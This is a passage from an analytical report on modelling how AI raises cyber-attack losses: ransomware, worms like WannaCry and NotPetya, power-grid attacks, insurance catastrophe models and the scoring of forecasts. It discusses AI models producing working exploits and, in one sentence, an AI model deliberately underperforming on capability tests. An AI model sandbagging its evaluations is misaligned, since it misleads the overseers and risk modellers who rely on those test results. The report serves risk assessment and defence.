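| Damage per success | 0% | 0% |

Murray and colleagues use the same method, which they describe as a Shapley attribution. This technique averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. In a model that only multiplies its factors, the order doesn't affect the logarithms, so the average is the factor's own logarithm.

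Reversing one factor can save a defender more than that factor's share of the increase. The extra groups account for 24% of the increase, or about $237 million, but preventing them from joining would reduce the loss by $342 million, because each extra group also benefits from the higher success rate and the extra attempts.

### The output for one SaferAI scenario

The small-firm ransomware scenario is an example of real inputs. For the baseline, Murray and colleagues estimated that about 700 criminal teams worldwide attack with rented ransomware, and that around 200 of them have about ten members. They assumed that 40% of these 200 teams attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those teams both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in by exploiting a vulnerability, which leaves about ten teams.

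The assumed rate of 200 attempts per group a year is a compromise between three calculations. One based on the working time available to ten people gave 150, one based on records of past successes gave 350, and one based on the income needed to keep a group together gave 400. With a 6.4% success rate and about $815,000 in damage per success, the annual loss is roughly $100 million.

That figure comes from multiplying the most likely values. The next table gives the simulated results for attackers with AI, based on answers from the AI model that played five experts. "Late 2025" means the best AI available then, and "all tasks" means an AI system that can solve every task in both tests. The peak is the researchers' estimate of the most likely value.

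| | AI | Low (5th percentile) | Peak | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Late 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| | All tasks | 5 | 18 | 64 |
| Attempts per group | Late 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| | All tasks | 72 | 250 | 712 |
| Probability of success | Late 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| | All tasks | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Annual loss | Late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
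| | All tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The baseline of roughly $100 million is not comparable with the peak of $103 million for the AI of late 2025, because the first is a product of most likely values and the second is the peak of a simulated distribution. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. For late-2025 AI, multiplying the peaks of the nine technical steps gives a success rate of about 11%, but the simulated success rate peaks at 1.6%. (If the victim's decision to pay counts as a tenth step, the product is 3.7%.) In a long chain, at least one step usually comes out well below its most likely value, which lowers the whole product. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating uplift from the simulated means with and without AI.

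The range for late-2025 AI is also very wide, with the high figure about 200 times the low one. The researchers found that all four factors contributed about equally to this uncertainty across their scenarios. Better data on just one factor, such as the number of attackers, would therefore narrow the range only a little.

### Results across the nine scenarios

The estimated loss rose above the baseline in seven of SaferAI's nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. The largest increase was in the simplest crime, phishing followed by invoice fraud, because the simulated experts thought AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about their recipients. Estimated losses rose further for AI that could solve every test task. For example, in the sabotage of a large electricity company, the simulated experts thought that current AI could not help much with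 sophisticated exploits, but that AI able to solve every task probably could.

Uplift did not rise or fall consistently with the attackers' skill, and none of the four risk factors dominated. In the data breach scenario, late-2025 AI did not improve the success rate, but the number of attacks rose so much that losses still increased. Attempts per attacker were not the largest driver in any scenario. The simulated experts thought that more attacks would attract the police and that groups lacked the infrastructure for them.

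The evidence on whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets is mixed. In the ransomware scenarios, AI drew more groups towards small firms and sharply increased the number of successful attacks on them, with only small changes for large firms. In the sabotage scenarios, the number of attackers grew more for large electricity companies than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

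Most of these results may well understate the uplift, since the human experts' estimates for small-firm ransomware were far above the simulated ones at both levels of AI capability. The human distribution was also more skewed. More than three-quarters of its draws gave an uplift below the mean, which is the headline figure, because a minority of very high draws pulled the mean up.

#### Which attack steps improve most

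According to the summary of SaferAI's study, AI helps most with three types of attack step: execution (running malicious code), impact (such as encrypting files) and initial access. The results section adds lateral movement and privilege escalation. The longer list is safer to cite, but neither is a firm ranking. Initial access, for example, was among the most important steps in many scenarios but had a negative effect in others.

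The choice of questions probably shaped the list as well. The researchers asked only about steps that succeed less than 85% of the time without AI. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, this excluded finding the important machines, collecting data, communicating with the malware and sending the data out. The experts estimated the remaining five types of step, which are the same five on the longer list. A defender therefore can't conclude from the list that AI gives no help with the other steps.

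#### Why AI appeared to reduce two losses

The estimated loss fell below the baseline in two scenarios, espionage against a weapons contractor and ransomware against a large firm. This is partly because the simulated experts expected the AI tools of late 2025 to mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. In the ransomware scenario, this mainly lowered their estimates of the ransom, so the loss fell even though attacks succeeded more often. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell slightly. Because the factors are multiplied together, a 10% fall in each would reduce the loss by about a third.

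The other part is an artefact of the ranges' shapes. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long upper end, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ones. For example, a baseline for the number of groups with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 49 has a PERT mean of 15. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but gives a range from 5 to 15, the mean falls by a third, to 10.

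A real fall is also unlikely because a state's best hacking team can stop using a tool that makes its work worse. Access to AI should therefore seldom make the team less effective for long. The simulated experts said that such a team could probably limit the problem.

Narrower ranges could also have lowered the estimates in the other six scenarios that rely on simulated experts. A modeller could avoid this artefact by asking experts for a multiplier instead of a new value. An expert who thought AI made no difference would answer "1", and the simulation would multiply every draw from the baseline distribution by 1, leaving its shape unchanged.

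### Correlated inputs

Two inputs are correlated if one tends to be high, or tends to be low, when the other is high. The simulation captures one source of correlation by drawing each expert's answers together. But once the test scores are fixed, it draws the factors independently from that expert's distributions, so it misses correlations such as the tendency of a higher success rate to attract more attackers.

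A cause shared by several steps can affect the range of results much more than the average. In the worked example, suppose the two doubling times are equally likely. AI progresses at one speed for every step, so each run of the simulation should use the same doubling time for all four steps. The delayed success rate is then either 9.5% or 14.0%, with an average of 11.7%. If the simulation drew a separate doubling time for each step, the average would barely change, at 11.6%, but each extreme would occur in only one run in 16 instead of one in two, so the result would look much more certain than it is.

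Shared steps cause a similar problem. Suppose an attacker needs a stolen password, which works half the time, and then has two independent ways to take control, each with a 60% chance. Each complete route has a 30% chance, so treating the routes as independent gives 51%. The correct figure is 42%, because both routes fail if the password does:

**0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 42%**

Some inputs are negatively correlated. Murray and colleagues calculated one of their estimates, 350 attempts a year, from the number of recorded successes and an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the rate is really 6.4%, the same records imply nearly 550 attempts. The data limit the number of successes, so the more attempts there are, the lower the success rate must be. A simulation that draws the two independently will sometimes combine many attempts with a high success rate and produce far more victims than anyone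 has observed.

The most serious shared cause may be the test score. If testers fail to draw out an AI model's full ability, or if the model deliberately underperforms, every risk factor in every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other input once modellers include it. A shared cause also affects the total loss across scenarios. If two attacks each have a 10% chance of costing $1 billion, the average total is $200 million whether or not they are connected. But the chance of losing $2 billion is 1% if they are independent and 10% if the same AI model makes both possible.

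### Skewed losses, means and medians

Most cyber-attacks cost their victims fairly little, but a few cost a great deal. Suppose that 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $200,000 each and the remaining one costs $80.2 million. The median is $200,000, but the mean is $1 million. Multiplying the 500 successful attacks in the worked example by the mean gives the correct total of $500 million, while multiplying by the median gives $100 million.

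Published averages aren't always labelled as means or medians. For the small-firm ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues started from an "average" ransom payment of $106,000 in a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos. They treated it as a median and converted it to a mean of $550,000, using the ratio of the mean ransom demand to the median in an earlier Sophos survey. Since about 30% of victims pay, this adds $165,000 to the damage per attack. If $106,000 was already a mean, the ransom adds only $32,000 and the total damage is 16% lower. That change is fairly small because most of the cost is recovery.

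Even without rare disasters, multiplying several uncertain inputs produces a skewed result. Suppose that in the original worked example, the number of groups, the attempts and the damage each have a standard deviation of 40% of their mean, and that each step's success rate is about as uncertain as it would be after 12 observed attempts. If all seven inputs are independent, the mean annual loss stays at $500 million, but the median is about $340 million and 90% of draws fall between roughly $70 million and $1.5 billion. The most likely loss therefore differs from the expected loss, so an analyst has to say which one a report gives.

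The choice of summary statistic also changes the apparent effect of AI. In SaferAI's small-firm scenario, moving from late-2025 AI to AI that solves every task multiplies the annual loss by 3.4 at the 5th percentile, 1.9 at the peak and 1.7 at the 95th percentile. If the distributions are roughly lognormal (bell-shaped when plotted on a logarithmic scale), the median rises from about $124 million to $297 million, a factor of 2.4, and the mean from about $450 million to $780 million, a factor of 1.7.

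The mean is the right choice for adding up losses or comparing them with the cost of a defence, because it includes the expensive cases. It is also most sensitive to the top of the range, where estimates are weakest. SaferAI's experts gave ranges for average damage, and Murray and colleagues warn that people find it hard to judge extreme losses by intuition. This is one reason to model rare catastrophes separately. Reporting the mean, median, and 5th and 95th percentiles at least shows readers how much depends on the extremes.

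### Static, time-stepped and agent-based simulation

SaferAI's models are static, meaning each estimates the loss for a single year with AI capability and defences held fixed. Murray and colleagues chose static models because they were looking only one year ahead and had little data. Such models are quick to run and easy to check, and they suit comparisons between two AI systems in otherwise identical conditions.

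A static calculation is less suitable when conditions change during the period. In the worked example with the faster doubling time and the access delay, the success rate rises from 7.6% after 12 months to 14.0% after 24. Applying the final rate to the whole second year, with the original numbers of groups and attempts, gives a loss of $1.40 billion. A time-stepped simulation, which recalculates the rate during the year, gives $1.06 billion. The static figure correctly estimates the annual rate of loss at the end of the second year but overstates the loss during that year by about a third.

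Time steps also let a modeller include delays. A common model with time steps is the Markov model, in which things move between a few states with fixed probabilities at each step. Suppose that each month, 30% of firms with exposed servers patch them, and new flaws expose 10% of the firms that were safe. In the long run, 25% of firms are exposed. If AI finds flaws faster and the 10% becomes 20%, the exposed share rises to 32.5% after one month and 36% after two, and eventually settles at 40%. A static model could give the 25% and the 40%, but not how long the change takes.

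Murray and colleagues considered Markov models and Petri nets, which can follow several processes at once, but judged that both methods need too many states and too many figures that nobody has observed. A static network can sometimes represent a sequence of events without modelling time. Jackson and colleagues point to a model by Khakzad and colleagues (2013) of how an accident in one unit of an industrial plant spreads to others. A similar network could represent how a breach spreads from a software supplier to its customers, but not how quickly it spreads.

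In an agent-based simulation, the modeller represents each criminal group and each firm separately and gives them rules. A group might attack whichever type of firm it expects to make the most money from, and a firm might buy better defences after an attack. Total losses then result from how all the groups and firms behave together, instead of from one formula. The modeller can therefore study effects that are not visible in averages, such as criminals moving from well-defended firms to weaker ones, or many groups competing for the same few easy targets.

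However, a simulation's rules can matter more than its data. Suppose an attempt on a small firm has a 5% chance of a $100,000 ransom, worth $5,000 on average, and an attempt on a large firm has a 1% chance of $1 million, worth $10,000. If every group chooses the target worth more on average, they all attack large firms. If large firms then improve their defences and the chance falls to 0.4%, an attempt on one is worth $4,000, and every group switches to small firms at once. Real criminals differ in their skills and habits, so only some would switch. A modeller needs evidence of how groups choose their victims to predict how many would, but groups seldom reveal how they choose.

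For a projection two or three years ahead, a time-stepped version of the four-factor formula is probably the best compromise. It needs only a few more inputs than a static model, mainly how fast attackers adopt AI and defenders respond, and it can include the feedback between losses and security spending. An agent-based simulation is more useful for a narrower question, such as whether protecting large firms would shift attacks to small ones. If several plausible sets of rules for the agents all gave the same answer, that answer would be worth acting on even without a reliable figure for the total loss.

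## Modelling rare attacks with very large losses

Ransomware attacks succeed often enough for a modeller to compare an estimate with each year's victims, but this isn't possible for an attack that happens once in several decades. Suppose a type of attack has a 2% chance of happening in any year and would cost $100 billion. It adds $2 billion to the expected annual loss, but there is an 82% chance that ten years of records contain no example, in which case averaging them would put the loss at zero. If the attack happened once in those ten years, the average would be $10 billion a year, five times too high.

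Data on ordinary crime can't fill this gap. For example, we can't tell from the average cost of an invoice fraud whether one piece of malware could disable ten million computers in a day.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Losses have a heavy tail if large ones become rarer only slowly as their size increases. A common example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an attack costs more than x is:

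**P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α**

Here m is the smallest loss counted, and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 2, losses above $10 billion are 100 times rarer than losses above $1 billion, and the costliest 1% of attacks account for 10% of the expected loss. If α is 1.2, losses above $10 billion are 16 times rarer, and the costliest 1% account for 46%. So few large attacks are on record that a modeller can't reliably tell whether α is 1.2 or 2.

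In their July 2026 study of computer worms, Halstead and Righetti expect a heavy tail because worms spread exponentially. A few more hours of spread can multiply the number of victims by ten.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

A worm is malware that spreads by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each computer. Halstead and Righetti think the hardest part of making a destructive one is building what they call an "elite exploit", which has four features:

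- It needs no action from the victim, such as opening a file or visiting a web page.
- It lets the attacker run any code on the victim's computer from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's rights, which makes it easier to destroy backups.
- It works on more than 10 million systems.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had such an exploit, EternalBlue, by 2012. It attacked a file-sharing feature of Windows, and NSA analysts reportedly took nearly a year to develop it. A group called the Shadow Brokers later stole it. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

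North Korea's WannaCry worm appeared on 12 May and used EternalBlue to infect about 230,000 computers in seven hours, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. A security researcher then noticed that the worm checked a meaningless web address before encrypting anything, and stopped if the address was live. Registering the address halted most of the damage.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian attackers spread it through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. It moved within company networks but not between them, and it used stolen passwords to reach computers that had the patch. It infected multinationals such as the shipping company Maersk through their Ukrainian offices. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files.

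Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The NotPetya figure relies mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms and $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. This estimate may be too high, because rival firms probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian companies. A rougher calculation from a Ukrainian minister's claim gives $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, extrapolating from costs at the English health service gives about $1 billion worldwide, while using NotPetya's cost per infection gives up to $4 billion.

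Halstead and Righetti suggest that these may be the most expensive cyber-attacks ever. However, Uddagiri (2026), in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*, cites an estimate of £1.9 billion ($2.58 billion) for the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. If WannaCry cost only $1 billion, an attack on a single company has since cost more.

Two such worms since 2009 imply an annual probability of about 13% and an expected loss of roughly $1 billion a year. Both figures are very uncertain. Two events in 17 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 70 years to one every two or three years. NotPetya accounts for about 91% of the damage. Both worms also depended on the same leak, so they are closer to one event than to two independent ones.

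### Whether exploits were the main obstacle

Before 2005, amateurs regularly released worms that spread widely. The email worm ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers in 2000. Email filters and automatic patches then made it much harder for worms to spread. In the data Halstead and Righetti use, which run to 2023, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009, and both appeared within 11 weeks of the EternalBlue leak. This pattern is their main evidence that a lack of elite exploits had held attackers back.

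Prices are evidence that most of the tens of thousands of professional hackers cannot build elite exploits. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while software that encrypts or wipes a victim's files sells for about $1,000. If most professional hackers could build elite exploits, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

Even with a working exploit, building a worm on the scale of WannaCry can't be easy. Anyone could download EternalBlue in April 2017, yet no lone hacker used it to build such a worm before most users had installed the patch. WannaCry's own code contained many errors, although a state's hackers wrote it.

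Russia or North Korea may also have already had elite exploits and saved them for espionage, because an exploit used in a worm soon stops working. In that case, the leak made them more willing to attack but no more capable. AI that made new exploits cheap to develop could also make states more willing to attack, so a modeller who raised only the capability of less-skilled attackers would miss part of the risk.

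A worm may not need an elite exploit. Attackers might combine several weaker exploits, or infect computers through popular websites. AI could therefore make destructive worms easier to build before it passes a test of whether it can develop elite exploits.

### The worm model

For each of the five attacker levels on RAND's scale, Halstead and Righetti estimate capability (C), the probability that an attacker at that level could launch a data-damaging worm within a year. They also estimate willingness (W), the probability that at least one attacker at that level would launch one if able. D is the damage from an attack.

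**pᵢ = Cᵢ × Wᵢ**

**P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)**

**expected damage = P(attack) × D**

The product of the five terms in brackets is the chance that nobody attacks. The expected damage that AI adds is the difference between the results with and without better AI. The model covers only the first major attack in a year, because that attack could inspire copycats or lead to better defences.

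Capability has two parts: building the exploit and doing everything else. The table gives Halstead and Righetti's median estimates, assuming no further progress in AI. The last column is the product of the other three, which only approximates the result of their simulation.

| Attackers | At least one is willing | Can build an elite exploit | Can do the rest | Annual chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
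| OC1 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| OC2 | 85% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.007% |
| OC3 | 4% | 6% | 33% | 0.08% |
| OC4 | 4% | 33% | 100% | 1.3% |
| OC5 | 3% | 95% | 100% | 2.9% |

Together, these give a 4.2% chance of an attack each year, nearly all of it from states. Among about a million hobbyists, at least one is almost certainly willing to release a destructive worm, but none can build one. The most capable states can build one, but they would risk retaliation and damage to their own economies. NotPetya, for example, also hit Russian companies.

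Halstead and Righetti then suppose that a study finds AI enables 25% of OC2 hackers to build elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Changing only that figure in the table raises the OC2 hackers' annual chance of an attack to 1.7% and the total to 5.8%. If AI also raised their chance of doing the rest of the attack from 8% to 50%, the total would be 14.4%. The increase therefore depends heavily on whether an AI system that can write exploits can also write worms. Halstead and Righetti think it probably could, because both tasks draw on general coding ability.

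The formula underestimates the risk when many people are willing to attack. An 85% chance that at least one person is willing corresponds to an average of about two willing people. If 100 people were willing, and each independently had a 2% chance of being able to do all the work, the chance of at least one attack would be 87%. The model would still give about 2%, because willingness can't exceed 100% and the model assumes that everyone at a given level is equally capable. Halstead and Righetti say that they should perhaps have included the number of attackers separately. That number may be small, since low-skilled attackers released only four to nine destructive worms between 1998 and 2005, when releasing one was much easier.

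#### How much damage a worm could do

WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours. If it had spread at that rate for eight more hours, it would have infected 24 million computers in total and caused about $210 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti consider such extrapolations too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of vulnerable machines, and defenders disconnect theirs. A company that has already stopped work also loses little more when its remaining computers fail.

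They give more weight to scenarios that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2019, in which a worm encrypts about 30 million computers or more and costs $85 billion to $193 billion. Windows has become more secure since 2017, so they use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound for an attack today. Their lower bound is $10 billion in their discussion of damage but $1 billion in their risk calculation.

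These choices strongly affect the damage estimates. Suppose damage is lognormal, with 5% of attacks costing less than $1 billion and 5% more than $150 billion. The median is $12 billion and the mean is $39 billion. Only 8% of attacks cost more than $100 billion, but they account for 56% of the expected damage. Raising the lower figure from $1 billion to $10 billion would triple the median, while making $150 billion a strict maximum would reduce the mean to about $23 billion.

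### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters took part in each of two waves, along with eight experts in the first (July and August 2025) and four in the second (December 2025 and January 2026). The estimates of capability and willingness come from the second wave, so each expert median depends only on the middle two of four answers.

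AI that meets the 25% condition adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major attack, whether the model uses the authors' estimates, the experts' or the superforecasters'. Even so, these estimates differ widely on who would attack. The median expert saw a 35% chance that at least one of the most capable states would be willing, compared with the authors' 3%. For well-known criminal groups and others at OC3, the median superforecaster put the chance at 90% and the authors put it at 4%.

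Multiplying each group's medians, as in the table, puts the annual chance of an attack without better AI at 4% for the authors, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. The experts' figure is hard to reconcile with the record, because if the chance had been 38% every year since 2009, the probability of two or fewer attacks would have been only about 2%.

The first wave also asked for direct estimates of the total risk, which avoid the model's assumptions.

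| Direct estimate for 2026 | Group | Without better AI | With AI that meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

All four estimates rise by a factor of three to five. But Halstead and Righetti find the baseline damage figures implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. Very unlikely outcomes explain part of the difference. The median superforecaster gave a 35% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If we take a typical value from each range (about $320 million and $3.2 trillion), the more likely outcome adds about $110 million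 to the expected damage and the unlikely one adds about $3.2 billion. Nearly a third of the $10 billion total depends on a probability that nobody can distinguish from 0.01%.

The relative increase is probably more reliable than the totals, because an error that inflates both figures by the same factor doesn't affect their ratio. Even so, the experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the study.

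#### Safeguards, a head start and the arrival date

The survey's default assumption was an open-weight model with no safeguards. Respondents also considered two alternatives, a closed model with safeguards and an open-weight model released four months after Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers got an unrestricted version.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that either policy would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected safeguards to work mainly against less-skilled attackers, and many worried that more capable attackers would steal the model. Protection against less-skilled attackers still matters if most of the added risk comes from OC2 hackers, as the 25% condition suggests.

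Several respondents thought four months was too short. Halstead and Righetti estimate that users of common software install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months, which leaves defenders only 1 to 3.5 of the four months to find the flaws and write the patches. Some respondents also pointed out that attackers could keep using the model to find new flaws after its release.

In the study's summary, the median forecast for when AI will meet the 25% condition is 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative because of Mythos Preview, which appeared after the survey. On a set of Firefox flaws, Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. But none of the exploits Anthropic described had all four elite features.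 One took full control of computers running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by a user, but too few computers run FreeBSD for it to qualify.

The open-weight GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview at exploiting Chrome, so attackers may not have to wait until 2029. But an exploit that works only when someone visits a web page does not count as elite under this definition. Determining whether AI meets the condition would require a trial with moderately skilled hackers, not just a test of the model.

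### Why a power-grid attack is different

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe, estimates that to do $100 billion in damage, an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyber-attack on a grid has caused.

The first known blackout from a cyber-attack came in December 2015, when, according to TechCentral, hackers cut power to hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian homes for six hours. If that means 250,000 homes with two people in each, the total was 3 million person-hours without power. A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would total 16.8 billion person-hours, or 5,600 times as much.

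Van der Merwe examines two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a chain of failures and then keep the power off. In both cases, the main limit is the capacity to run a large operation rather than one narrow technical obstacle, because attackers would have to combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

How much AI raises the risk of a rare attack depends on whether attackers face one obstacle or many. If they face one obstacle and overcome it 0.1% of the time, AI that raises the rate to 25% makes success 250 times as likely. If they face ten independent obstacles and have a 30% chance of overcoming each, the whole attack succeeds about six times in a million. AI that removed one of these obstacles would raise this only to about 20 in a million, but AI that raised every chance from 30% to 60% would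 make the attack about 1,000 times as likely to succeed.

The number of targets has a similar effect. If attackers must disable at least 40 of 50 independent targets, a 50% success rate at each gives them about a 1 in 84,000 chance overall, while an 80% rate gives them a 58% chance. As with the 32 steps of The Last Ones, steady progress in AI could therefore leave the risk negligible for years and then raise it quickly. The targets may not be independent either. If many of them run the same vulnerable software, a single exploit could work against many of them at once.

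GovAI concludes that a $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically against it. An AI system that let less-skilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious dangers in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to launch one, but fear of retaliation and escalation appears to restrain them outside wartime. A $10 billion attack looks much easier to carry out and may be a more useful threshold.

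Security officials often sound more worried. Axios' *The Big One* (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts to describe a major AI-enabled attack, and several pointed to utilities. The two views are compatible, because one electricity company can be easy to attack even if a week-long blackout across much of the country is very hard to cause.

Estimates of the cost differ too. Fortune (2015) describes a Lloyd's scenario in which a cyber-attack cuts power to 93 million Americans, with insured losses of $71 billion or more. Lloyd's set its likelihood at one in 200 a year, although nothing similar had happened before. Insurance Journal puts the total economic loss at up to $1 trillion, ten times the damage in van der Merwe's scenario, which affects a similar number of people. A $1 trillion attack adds $5 billion to the expected annual loss if its annual probability is one in 200,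 but only $100 million if the probability is one in 10,000.

### How insurers model shared failures

Insurers face a related problem, because one failure can lead to claims from many clients at once. Uddagiri cites the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods, which analysts treated as a single event costing £270 million to £440 million. That October, a 15-hour fault in Amazon's cloud service disrupted thousands of companies without any attack.

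A catastrophe model starts with a large set of possible events, such as a cloud outage or a worm, and gives each an annual probability. It also needs data on which of the insurer's clients depend on each provider or piece of software. A Monte Carlo simulation then generates thousands of possible years. For each year, it draws the events that occur, finds the affected clients and adds up what the insurer would owe.

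Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each independently has a 2% annual chance of a $1 million claim. Claims average $20 million a year and exceed about $31 million in one year in 100. Suppose instead that each client's independent risk is 1%, but there is also a 2% annual chance that a shared cloud provider fails and causes a $1 million claim from each of 500 clients. Claims still average $20 million a year, but they exceed about $510 million in one year in 100.

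An exceedance curve plots the probability that losses will exceed each amount. Kaplan and Garrick preferred it to an average. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives three points on such a curve for the loss ratio, which is an insurer's claims as a percentage of its premiums. According to the company's models, the ratio has a 25% chance in a given year of being at least 10 percentage points above plan, a 10% chance of being at least 20 points above, and a chance in the low single digits of being at least 30 points above. The chance that it is between 10 and 20 points above plan is therefore 15%. A 10% annual chance means a "return period" of ten years, but such a year can still occur twice in a row.

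Worldwide cyber insurance premiums were close to $15 billion in 2025, so a 30-point rise in the loss ratio across the market would cost insurers about $4.5 billion. CyberCube reports that US insurers saw an average rise of that size in 2019, when ransomware spread rapidly. If the annual chance of such a rise is 3%, there was a 19% chance of at least one between 2019 and 2025, so the 2019 losses neither confirm nor refute the 3% estimate.

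AI can change the curve by making attacks more frequent, more damaging or more likely to hit many clients together. CyberCube's catastrophe model has a "High" setting for periods when attacks are easier to launch or attackers are less afraid of visible disruption, and the company thinks Mythos may have caused both. In its latest model, Moody's assumes that attackers develop exploits faster than before, and attributes this partly to AI. Both companies sell these models to insurers, and neither gives a figure for how much AI adds to losses.

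In the lognormal worm example, frequency and damage affect different parts of the curve. The table starts with an assumed 5% annual chance of an attack, then triples that chance, and then also doubles the damage from every attack.

| | 5% chance of an attack | 15% chance | 15% chance and double the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of losing over $1 billion | 4.8% | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| Over $10 billion | 2.8% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
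| Over $100 billion | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Expected annual loss | $2.0 billion | $5.9 billion | $11.7 billion |

More frequent attacks triple the expected loss, the chance of losing over $1 billion and the chance of losing over $100 billion. Doubling the damage hardly affects the chance of losing over $1 billion, but it doubles the other two figures. An insurer that looked only at how often large attacks happen would miss the increase in damage until one of the most expensive attacks occurred.

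## Checking projections against events

Ransomware and invoice fraud, unlike destructive worms, are common enough to test a projection within a year or two, provided the modeller recorded the prediction beforehand.

### Recording and scoring predictions

A testable prediction specifies a quantity, a date, a source for the result, and a range with a probability. A modeller might predict, with 90% confidence, that one insurer's clients with 75 to 250 employees will make between 500 and 900 ransomware claims in 2027. The prediction should also state which AI systems the model assumes attackers have. SaferAI's projections are conditional on AI capability, so faster AI progress than expected would not prove them wrong.

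Official forecasts rarely include all of this. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and so increase attacks on unpatched systems. On the UK government's scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. But the forecast doesn't specify the size of the increase, so even a tiny one would make it true.

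A newer NCSC forecast is easier to check, because one well-documented case would settle whether it came true. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the agency thinks attackers will "likely" (55–75%) use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports a warning by the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Nobody can score that warning, because it has no number and no end date.

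A common measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 65% scores 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time requires no knowledge and scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 has done worse than that.

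For a range, the score has to penalise both misses and vagueness:

**interval score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the result misses it**

Here α is the probability the forecaster assigned to results outside the range, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. Suppose one model predicts 500 to 900 claims and another predicts 100 to 3,000. If the result is 700, the first model scores 400 and the second 2,900. If the result is 1,100, the first scores 400 + 20 × 200 = 4,400 and the second still scores 2,900, so the model with the wider range has the better (lower) score.

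SaferAI's 90% range for the annual loss from small-firm ransomware with the AI of late 2025 runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. Almost any plausible loss would fall inside that range, so a result inside it would be only weak evidence for the model. With ranges this wide, modellers should score the logarithms of the losses, so that an error by a factor of two counts equally at $10 million and at $1 billion. They should also score a simple baseline, such as last year's figure plus last year's growth. If a model with dozens of expert estimates can't beat that baseline, it isn't worth building as a forecasting tool, though defenders may still learn from it where the risk comes from.

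### Finding the part that failed

A forecast of total loss can be nearly right even when most of its inputs are wrong. In this invented example, the loss is only 25% below the forecast.

| | Forecast | Result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Attempts per group | 60 | 150 | 2.5 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.5 million | 0.5 |
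| Annual loss | $600 million | $450 million | 0.75 |

The modeller should correct the estimates of attempts, success rate and damage separately. A modeller who saw only the totals might lower every future forecast by a quarter. If the groups then moved to richer victims and the damage returned to $1 million, losses would reach $900 million, but the revised model would still predict $450 million. The modeller should also keep the old version of the model as a record of what it predicted.

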